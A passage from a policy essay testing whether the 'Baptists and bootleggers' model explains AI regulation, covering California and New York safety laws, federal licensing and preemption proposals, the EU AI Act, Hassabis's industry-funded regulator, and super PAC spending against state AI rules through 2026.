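We can apply this to the clauses that would have sheltered incumbents. Requiring a licence to train models would have sheltered them most. OpenAI's chief executive recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023, but none of these state laws requires a licence, and OpenAI's SB 1047 letter did not ask California for one. A low threshold would have covered newcomers, but Anthropic wanted the threshold to be adjustable only upwards. Duties on people who adapt open models would have discouraged a cheap form of competition, but Anthropic asked for an exemption. Compulsory audits would have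 burdened smaller labs more, and legislators cut them from SB 53 after trade groups objected.

On this evidence, the companies acted more like businesses trying to lower their own costs than like bootleggers. The important exceptions are the removal of uniform pricing, which Anthropic helped bring about, and the liability advantage of an audit under California's new laws. Both are more specific than the usual accusation that a lab must be seeking capture because it supports a safety law at all.

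Published letters are limited evidence, because a company can ask for a high threshold in writing and for something else in a private meeting with a legislator, and the text of a law does not record who suggested each line. Anthropic's letters are useful partly because we can compare them with later drafts to see which requests succeeded. There is less evidence for the other labs and for New York, so a hidden bargain is harder to rule out.

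### What would count against the model

To show that the model explains state AI laws, its defenders need to identify a clause that moves customers or money from a rival to the company that wanted the clause. A company's support for a law isn't enough, since the company may have simpler reasons for supporting it.

SB 53 is close to a counterexample to the model. It has sincere moral backers, it passed, and the companies it burdens are the largest in the industry. If nobody earns a rent from it and it is still in force in five or ten years, it will be hard to reconcile with Yandle's "It takes both". Wilson's idea that a campaigner can get a law passed despite a few unwilling companies would explain it better. Anthropic could have gained a reputation for caution without the law, which weakens the possible defense that a better reputation was its rent.

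It would also count against the model if a large lab campaigned to keep small companies exempt when legislators wanted to include them, or if a lab supported both audits and public money to pay for smaller developers' audits. It would count for the model if the labs that now accept a $500 million threshold began asking states to lower it, or fought to make a court defence depend on an audit from one of a few approved firms.

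California may provide the evidence fairly soon. Newsom's September 2026 order also set up an expert group to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The group will have to decide whether to recommend compulsory audits and where to set any threshold, and each lab will be able to tell it which companies should pay.

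## Federal and European rules: what the model predicts and what happened

Andreessen's and Yandle's predictions were mainly about national governments. Andreessen expected the large AI companies to get a cartel of approved suppliers, and Yandle expected endless cooperation between companies and officials. By December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union required a licence to train or sell an AI model. But companies' requests to Washington for binding rules were far more detailed than in 2023, and some of those rules would protect the companies.

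### The licence that Congress never enacted

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could, as Reason quotes him, "take that license away". He said the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Microsoft backed licensing within days and added that the most capable models should run only in licensed data centres. Microsoft operates some of the largest data centres in the world, so a follower of Yandle would have examined this clause most closely. Even if a threshold exempted small model developers, a small cloud company would have needed a licence to host the most capable models.

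IBM, whose representative testified beside Altman, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for risky uses of AI. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in their outline for an AI law, but Congress did not enact it. By then OpenAI had competitors with strong models, and its enthusiasm for licensing later faded. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

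The licensing cartel did not appear. A defender of the model could say that OpenAI wanted licensing while it led the market and dropped the idea once it expected to have to wait for a licence. That is possible, but a company that was merely embarrassed by its own proposal would have behaved the same way.

### An order that lasted less than fifteen months

The main federal action on AI in 2023 was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October. It used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23.

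The order required companies to file reports but not to get permission, so a company could release a model whatever its tests had found. The department never finished the rule that would have made the reporting routine through the quarterly survey whose cost Rinehart tried to estimate. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The order was revoked as soon as the presidency changed hands, even though it had sincere supporters and the largest labs had voluntarily accepted similar commitments a few months before it was signed. This does not necessarily contradict Yandle, because an executive order is not the hard-won political bargain he described in 1983. A president can sign or cancel one without assembling a majority. California wrote comparable duties into a statute in September 2025, and they were still in force in December 2026. The legal form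 of a rule may therefore matter more to its survival than the coalition behind it.

Companies also had little reason to defend the order. Reporting was a small burden for the labs and did not hinder smaller rivals, which were not training models of that size. The revocation could be explained in the model's terms, since the order had Baptists but no bootlegger, but that explanation is easier to give afterwards than beforehand. Critics who saw the order as a benefit to the big labs have more trouble explaining the revocation, since none of those labs visibly campaigned to keep it.

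### The EU's AI Act

The EU did pass a law, the AI Act, which since 2 August 2025 has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The copyright and training-data duties apply to all these providers, including those of open models. Providers of models that are not open must also keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on their models. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

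A provider whose model crosses the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A provider can start selling without waiting for an answer, so these rules do not amount to a licence requirement.

The fines are one way the Act could burden small companies more than large ones. The maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to 3% of its revenue, and one with €50 million up to 30%. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to be fined the maximum, but its lawyers would have to consider the possibility. The Commission's power to impose these fines dates only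 from August 2026.

Companies lobbied for lighter terms until the last weeks of negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on the largest models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had helped Mistral. The final law kept the binding duties, the exemptions for open models and a code of practice that companies would help draft.

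In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in it. Some members of the European Parliament then suspected that Mistral, a European start-up, had been arguing on Microsoft's behalf. The investment was small, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules. Still, both start-ups and large firms sought weaker duties on models, which does not fit the idea that big companies want the rules and small ones resist them.

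### Who signed the code of practice

The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means.

| Company | Position on the code in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM | signed |
| Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Cohere | signed |
| xAI | signed only the chapter on safety and security |
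| Meta | refused |

The companies did not divide by size. Mistral signed rules it had tried to soften, while Meta refused because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but objected to the others, especially the one on copyright. Those other chapters apply to every provider, so they would have been more useful to an incumbent hoping to burden smaller rivals.

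Signing the code is weak evidence that the companies supported the Act, since they had to obey it anyway and the code made that simpler. It does suggest that most labs thought they could meet the duties.

### Safety duties in exchange for preemption

In the United States, companies returned to Congress in 2026 with a different request. On 3 June OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework based on state laws and a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a clause-by-clause commentary from a think tank, found that the blueprint specified preemption, which would benefit OpenAI, far more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods or assessors on which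 the company's safety duties would depend.

A day later Representatives Trahan and Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that offered a similar exchange. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check it every six months. Each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate how companies build AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both the audit requirement and the freeze on state rules would expire after the three years unless Congress renewed them.

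The draft would have benefited auditors. It would have guaranteed them customers and, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, made them immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited.

The draft had the form of a textbook bargain between Baptists and bootleggers, but the Baptists, here the safety groups, rejected it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Leicht writes that prominent groups called preemption a nonstarter and evidence of industry capture, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions. He thinks the groups were betting that they could get a better deal later, because public concern about AI was rising and states were passing laws. Broadband Breakfast's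 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states also opposed the freeze on state laws.

Smith and Yandle's advice to embarrass Baptists for the company they keep was unnecessary here, because the groups had read the clause the industry wanted and refused to accept it in exchange for the other clauses.

### Eighteen days under an export licence

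Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its own framework. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not stop a release, whereas Anthropic wanted tests like those for aircraft and a government power to block or reverse deployments that failed them.

The next day the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reports that the controls covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasons.

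Two weeks later, the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is quoted on the terms in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including those of future models. Lutnick said the company no longer needed an export licence. For 18 days, an American lab had needed something like the licence Altman proposed in 2023, but no statute set out how to get one.

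Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman says in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he dislikes "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Leicht calls the result "a licensing regime by executive fiat". It restrained the two leading sellers of closed models, but it could still protect them from competitors later. A lab that has already agreed procedures with the Commerce Department would have an advantage over a newcomer negotiating from scratch. The size of that advantage depends largely on whether officials publish the procedures and apply them to everybody.

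The episode also gave the labs a reason, unrelated to smaller rivals, to want legislation. A statute could set out when the government may stop a release, what it has to prove, and how long an order lasts. A company that fears the kind of threat McChesney described would value such limits.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

Hassabis's proposal of 14 July comes closest to the cartel described in Andreessen's essay. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. A firm that sells securities to the public normally has to belong to the Authority.

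The Decoder reports that Hassabis's proposed body would be funded by the industry and would begin with voluntary evaluations, then make them mandatory. It would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. If the evaluations became mandatory and the body could refuse a model, it would be issuing licences, and its funders would include every applicant's main competitors. A coordinated slowdown would also limit output, as the spotted owl restrictions limited timber production.

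But many safety advocates want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to profit, and supervision by a public agency could stop members from misusing the body. The list of supporters is also evidence against a cartel. Fortune (2026) names the chief executives of Block, a payments company, and Box, which stores files for businesses, alongside the leaders of Microsoft. Block and Box buy AI models and would pay more if the sellers formed a cartel, so their chief executives either did not expect one or had not looked closely.

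Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published his proposal. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report from three days later that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. This began what Smith and Yandle call the coordinated pattern, in which a government assembles the coalition.

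Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026. It does not appear to have existed by early December.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte split their draft into separate bills and put its safety duties into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers, each adding to the duties of the tier below.

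| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | publish a safety plan, have a yearly independent audit, register |
| Very large | also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

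The middle tier differs from the state laws. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and $17 million in annual sales would avoid the heavier duties in California but not under this tier. If its audit cost $1 million, that would be 6% of its revenue but would add only 0.3% to its AI spending, which is at least $333 million a year. The start-up could afford the audit, and the safety case for including it is strong, since a dangerous model can be trained with investors' money as well as customers' money.

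A less obvious problem with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that it counts later changes to a model, as well as the original training run, toward the model's training operations. Read literally, the bill could make a small company a frontier developer for substantially adapting somebody else's open-weight frontier model. The company would then have to publish reports and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. SB 1047 had a $10 million exemption for this situation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would decide what counts as a substantial modification. A sensible regulation could fix the problem, but a careless one could make open models much less attractive.

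Other clauses make the bill less like the scrubber law. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is the arrangement Anthropic wanted in California. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry. The bill requires no approval before a release, though the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the government would have to justify the order in any hearing. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This might not have prevented the June order, which relied on export law, but the labs had just learned how valuable such limits were.

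Groups interested in auditing were among the bill's warmest supporters. Fathom, which promotes a market of independent verifiers, called it the most complete federal framework for verification so far. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal to date, but did not want state laws to lapse before their federal replacements were ready. That is a practical worry, because the bill gives large developers at least a year to publish their plans and complete their first audits. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it leaves technical standards to the verifiers and can therefore adapt.

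As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

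So the groups that rejected the June draft gained by waiting, since they were offered a better clause five months later. But Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

### OpenAI's September essay and the White House accord

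In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September it made a larger request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calling for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do and promising to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI wanted itself and its competitors to face common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluation "gates" before deployment. It also reports that Brussels had just agreed to cut back a similar set of rules. A gate is closer than anything in the FRONTIER Act to the 2023 licence and to the government approval that Altman had called disastrous sixteen months earlier.

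A rule based on capability does not naturally exempt small companies. Models usually become cheaper to reproduce, so a start-up or an open-weight developer might reach the regulated level a year or two after the leaders and face the same requirements with far less money. Newsom's veto message made a respectable argument for such a rule. Whether OpenAI's version would protect it from competition depends on details the essay leaves to Congress, including who pays for the tests and whether a developer can release a model if the evaluator is late.

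On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it commits each company to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump presented it as a way for the industry to police itself. No court can enforce it. The accord applies only to its signatories, so it cannot raise a start-up's costs and, for now, protects no company from competition. It could protect the signatories later if judges or customers came to treat its terms as the minimum for a responsible company.

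### Comparing the requests of 2023 and 2026

The requests made in 2026 fit the model better in some ways. In 2023 the companies and the campaigners shared a concern but had hardly any specific provisions to agree on. By September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, had told reporters that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The leading labs also had much larger businesses to protect than in 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models.

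It is still hard to see how the bills would increase AI companies' profits. Preemption, which the industry has wanted from Congress more consistently than anything else, would lower costs for small companies as well as large ones. The rival AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. It covers only those that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so it would not apply to newcomers.

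The provisions that would shelter incumbents most are in the companies' own proposals, and legislators have left most of them out.

| Provision | Where it appears | Whom it could shelter | What would reduce the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | OpenAI's essay, Anthropic's framework, Hassabis's plan | labs that can sell existing models while they wait | a deadline for evaluators and public money for small developers |
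| A coordinated slowdown | Hassabis's plan | whichever labs lead when it begins | leaving the decision to government |
| A standards body funded by industry | Hassabis's plan | its founding members | an independent board and a strict public supervisor |
| Case-by-case talks about releases | Anthropic's June settlement | labs with established government contacts | one published procedure for everyone |
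| Counting the original training run | FRONTIER Act | labs whose models compete with adapted open ones | an exemption for cheap adaptations |
| Licences for verifiers | FRONTIER Act | the first auditors to get one | easy entry for qualified newcomers |

Evaluation before release deserves the most attention because three leading labs and many advocates want some form of it. A newcomer that spends just enough to reach the FRONTIER Act's middle tier spends about $28 million a month. If it had nothing else to sell, a three-month wait would cost it $83 million, while a two-week wait would cost about $13 million. Who gains would therefore depend more on the length of the wait than on the standard a model has to meet.

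Trahan's rewrite will also be informative once she publishes the text, because it keeps the audits but removes most of the preemption that the industry wanted in exchange. If a lab supports the bill on those terms, escaping state law cannot have been its only reason for supporting audits.

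## The same model applied to campaigns against AI regulation

In 2023 Marc Andreessen accused big AI companies of wanting rules because they would make money from them. Three years later, he and his business partner Ben Horowitz were among the largest donors to a campaign against AI rules. The model should also apply to their side, where a Baptist is someone who wants to block or remove a rule on moral or public-interest grounds, and a bootlegger is a business that expects to make money if that happens.

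### Why profit-seekers might stay out

*Does Freedom Need Bootleggers?*, a Cato Institute article, gives a reason to expect almost no bootleggers in campaigns against AI regulation. It treats freedom as a public good, like mosquito control, because everyone benefits no matter who pays for it. Cato and similar groups can argue for freedom, which makes them "freedom Baptists". But an organised industry gains more from using its influence to win one new favour for itself than from helping to remove everyone else's.

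The author also expects companies to change sides as they grow. Microsoft once fought antitrust action against itself and later supported European antitrust action against Google.

AI fits this theory poorly, because investors and executives have paid for one of the biggest deregulatory campaigns in American politics. Venture capital may explain the exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state laws cost each of 1,000 start-ups $200,000 a year. No single start-up would pay for a $25 million campaign to save that much. An investor who owned a fifth of 300 of them would save $12 million a year, or $120 million over ten years. The campaign would be worth its cost to that investor if it raised the chance of repeal by at least 21 percentage points or so.

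The Cato article also counts it as bootlegging when companies support a single national standard to avoid stricter state ones. American carmakers supported the Obama administration's fuel economy standards partly for this reason. AI companies often request a single national standard too, and a company that wants a weak federal AI law to replace strong state laws has the same motive.

### The moral arguments for fewer rules

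Dudley argues that the moral arguments that win change with the administration, and President Trump's first term is an example. The Cato Institute's *Deregulation Under Trump* recounts that Trump's counsel, Donald McGahn, called the unaccountable administrative state "a direct threat to individual liberty". Dudley also mentions voters' growing concern before the 2016 election that regulation served well-connected interests at the expense of ordinary Americans. On her account, the charge of regulatory capture can itself be a moral argument for removing rules.

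Campaigners against AI rules have added arguments about free expression, open science, small start-ups and competition with China. Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at a16z, made the first three in an interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. (The firm had recently bought the network that carries the podcast, but Labenz said he kept control of the content.)

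Perault thinks many proposed transparency rules probably violate the First Amendment, because courts rarely let the government force companies to publish controversial or speculative claims, and forecasts of long-term danger would be both. He would accept a short fact sheet with details such as the date a model's training data ends.

Perault argued that AI development is "just science. It's math", so the law should punish harmful uses and leave research alone. Labenz objected that some harms come too suddenly for punishment to help, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions. Perault replied that even after COVID, society did not impose new penalties on dangerous virus research, probably because the same research helps to stop outbreaks. But that describes what governments did, and people who fear another pandemic think the governments were wrong.

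None of these arguments depends on a16z's profits. The non-profit LAION, for example, which has no investors, campaigned for open-source AI. A civil liberties lawyer with no financial stake in AI could also object to compulsory statements about AI risk.

### Andreessen Horowitz and "Little Tech"

The firm calls its programme the "Little Tech" agenda. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and a colleague base it on the gap between a small developer and a trillion-dollar company.

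Perault told Labenz that a16z's position on regulation is connected "in a really important way to the economics of the firm". He said the firm wants some regulation partly because its funds last ten years, so it would lose money if harmful products set off a boom and then a crash.

Perault also objected to safety laws that apply to only five or ten companies, because their drafters assume that only a few companies will ever build frontier models. Critics more often complain that such laws burden small firms. Perault wants a founder with five or ten engineers to be able to try building one. A law like SB 53 wouldn't stop that founder, who would mainly need hundreds of millions of dollars for computing and would avoid the heaviest duties while sales were low.

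The firm has also invested in larger companies, including Mistral and Musk's xAI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes the political group that the firm helps to fund as "underwritten by investors in OpenAI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, a16z requested a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Removing those restrictions would save OpenAI and xAI money long before it helped a founder with five engineers.

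Start-ups have a better complaint about laws that cover ordinary businesses. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, argues that small developers cannot easily withdraw a product from one state or pass the cost of that state's rules on to customers. California's rules on automated decisions, which could cost a small business tens of thousands of dollars in the first year, are a fair example.

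But a16z would leave states free to regulate harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination. If that only means prosecuting offenders, honest start-ups will have few new costs. If states instead impose new duties on everyone who uses AI, start-ups will have to comply with them while model developers avoid them. In Laufer and colleagues' mathematical model, a large developer can profit from that arrangement.

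Perault's criticism of California's SB 813 was more precise. The 2025 version of the bill would have given protection from lawsuits to companies that chose to meet its standards, and he warned that only the biggest might be able to afford that protection. OpenAI supported the final version. Perault had his own interests, but he identified the kind of clause that Yandle would look for.

### A ten-year ban on state rules

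In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions.

In their advice on the administration's AI plan that spring, OpenAI, Meta, Google and a16z had asked Washington to override state laws. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework instead, and the trade group TechNet proposed a moratorium. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* reports that Altman, Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, backed the clause, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in the race with China. Amodei opposed it, along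 with trade unions, consumer groups and AI safety organisations.

The proposed moratorium had a public-interest argument and the support of businesses that expected to save money. It also had loose precedents. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 overrode state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Supporters often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which kept states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress (2025) replied that the tax law covered one well-defined activity, while the moratorium covered nearly everything a state might do about AI.

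Core Points' *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that companies that saw state laws as a threat to their survival would have accepted serious federal rules in exchange for preemption. Instead, they first sought preemption without offering anything in return. This suggests that they wanted less regulation as well as uniform regulation, though the first attempt may only have been an opening bid, since OpenAI offered to accept federal duties in exchange a year later.

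The coalition split on the right. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, describes how Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the clause without knowing it was there, then called it a violation of states' rights. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, feared that it would undo a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed it.

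Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main defender, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the ban to five years and added exemptions. Steve Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the clause, and in the early hours of 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

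The 99 Senate votes to remove the moratorium overstate the opposition to it, because they included supporters who had given up on passing it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied on the issue, recalled that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there", and Cruz himself voted to remove the clause.

The defeat still counts against Yandle's claim if "it takes both" means that having both groups is enough to succeed. It shows that the model leaves out the strength of the Baptists on the other side. Conservatives who would normally resist federal regulation objected to a federal ban on state regulation, and parents' fears for their children were easier to explain than compliance costs. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety — and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*, adds that people who fear catastrophe from AI and people who think such fears are overblown usually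 hold each other back, but here they were on the same side.

### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States that kept such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also called for a federal statute to override state rules but proposed to exempt child-safety laws, which addressed one of the complaints that had helped defeat the moratorium.

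Vice President J.D. Vance gave a more partisan reason for preemption, arguing that it would prevent "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). The essay also notes that some people in both parties have direct financial interests in AI.

The order fits Smith and Yandle's coordinated pattern fairly well, because the White House took charge of a cause that companies and campaigners already supported. White House adviser David Sacks already shared the companies' view of state laws. Nothing comparable happened on the safety side until the White House took up Hassabis's plan in 2026.

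But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and this one did not stop Illinois and California from passing audit laws in 2026. In March the White House sent Congress a framework for preemption, which Congress had not enacted by early December. a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment* discusses the framework alongside the risk that licensing would lead to regulatory capture.

### The race with China

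These campaigns relied on national security more than on any other moral argument. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and OpenAI told the administration that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts national security as a goal but argues that what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" fails to achieve it because it rests on three false assumptions.

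The first assumption is that a country which moves faster will keep its lead. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second assumption is that safeguards greatly slow companies down. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often attract investment, and credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and BYD. The third assumption is that being first without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to help propagandists and hackers in the near term, then to make biological weapons easier to obtain, and eventually to encourage countries to deploy systems that nobody can control.

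Abiri thinks the policy survives because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. In the model's terms, they are bootleggers with a convenient moral argument, but companies aren't the only ones concerned about China. Abiri grants that AI "certainly poses national security challenges". The 17 governors who opposed the moratorium endorsed "American AI dominance" in the same letter and had no evident commercial stake. Many safety advocates support chip export controls because they worry about what China's government would do with advanced AI.

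Abiri's evidence can also be read another way. If the gap is only 2%, a delay of a few months could reverse it. A short lead might then matter a great deal, especially if the leading country used it to automate AI research and pull further ahead. The GDPR's effect on new apps is also a counterexample to his optimism about regulation and innovation.

The strength of the China argument depends on the rule. It is strong against an immediate pause that binds only American labs, and weak against a duty to publish a safety plan, which would burden a frontier lab very little. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a harder case, because the delay is short but so is the American lead. The moratorium would have blocked all of these, along with laws on children's chatbots, which have little bearing on who leads in AI. A follower of Yandle should be as suspicious of a security argument used against all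 of these rules as of a safety argument used to support licensing.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the super PAC Leading the Future with plans for a $100 million network. Fortune (2025) reported that it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its main goal was to elect members of both parties who would support a federal policy and prevent a state-by-state approach. Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to resist state rules.

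The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. It also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which opposes state regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million in its filing. The difference may consist of pledges and money held by other parts of the network. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz in 2025. Other donors included Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir; the investor Ron Conway; and the AI search company Perplexity.

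The super PAC's first advertisements, in December 2025, put little emphasis on its cause. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" who would promote American technology investment and beat China. The ad did not mention AI directly. This was probably sensible, because in a Gallup poll a few months earlier, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety even if AI developed more slowly.

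The network's main target was Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, although Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of its backers. This is close to the covert pattern, since the advertisers used a complaint they are unlikely to have shared.

Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the outside spending:

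| Spender | Side | Amount | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | against Bores | over $8 million | a16z, the Brockmans and others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | for Bores | over $13 million | the Public First network |
| You Can Push Back | for Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | for Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to AI safety |
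| Michael Bloomberg | for Micah Lasher | at least $10 million | his own money |

Larsen has also invested in Anthropic, so both sides had donors with money in AI labs.

Lasher won the June primary by about 39% to 35%. It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, because Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when the group entered the race to 31% on the eve of the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. The attacks brought Bores sympathetic national coverage, and his supporters on AI outspent his opponents by more than two to one. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either AI company involved in the race.

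Making an example of one legislator might still have frightened others. The cryptocurrency industry had spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 for that purpose. But within two months of the primary, Wiener was pushing ahead in California, and states kept passing AI laws. The protests at OpenAI that led the network to lose Brockman's second gift also came after this race.

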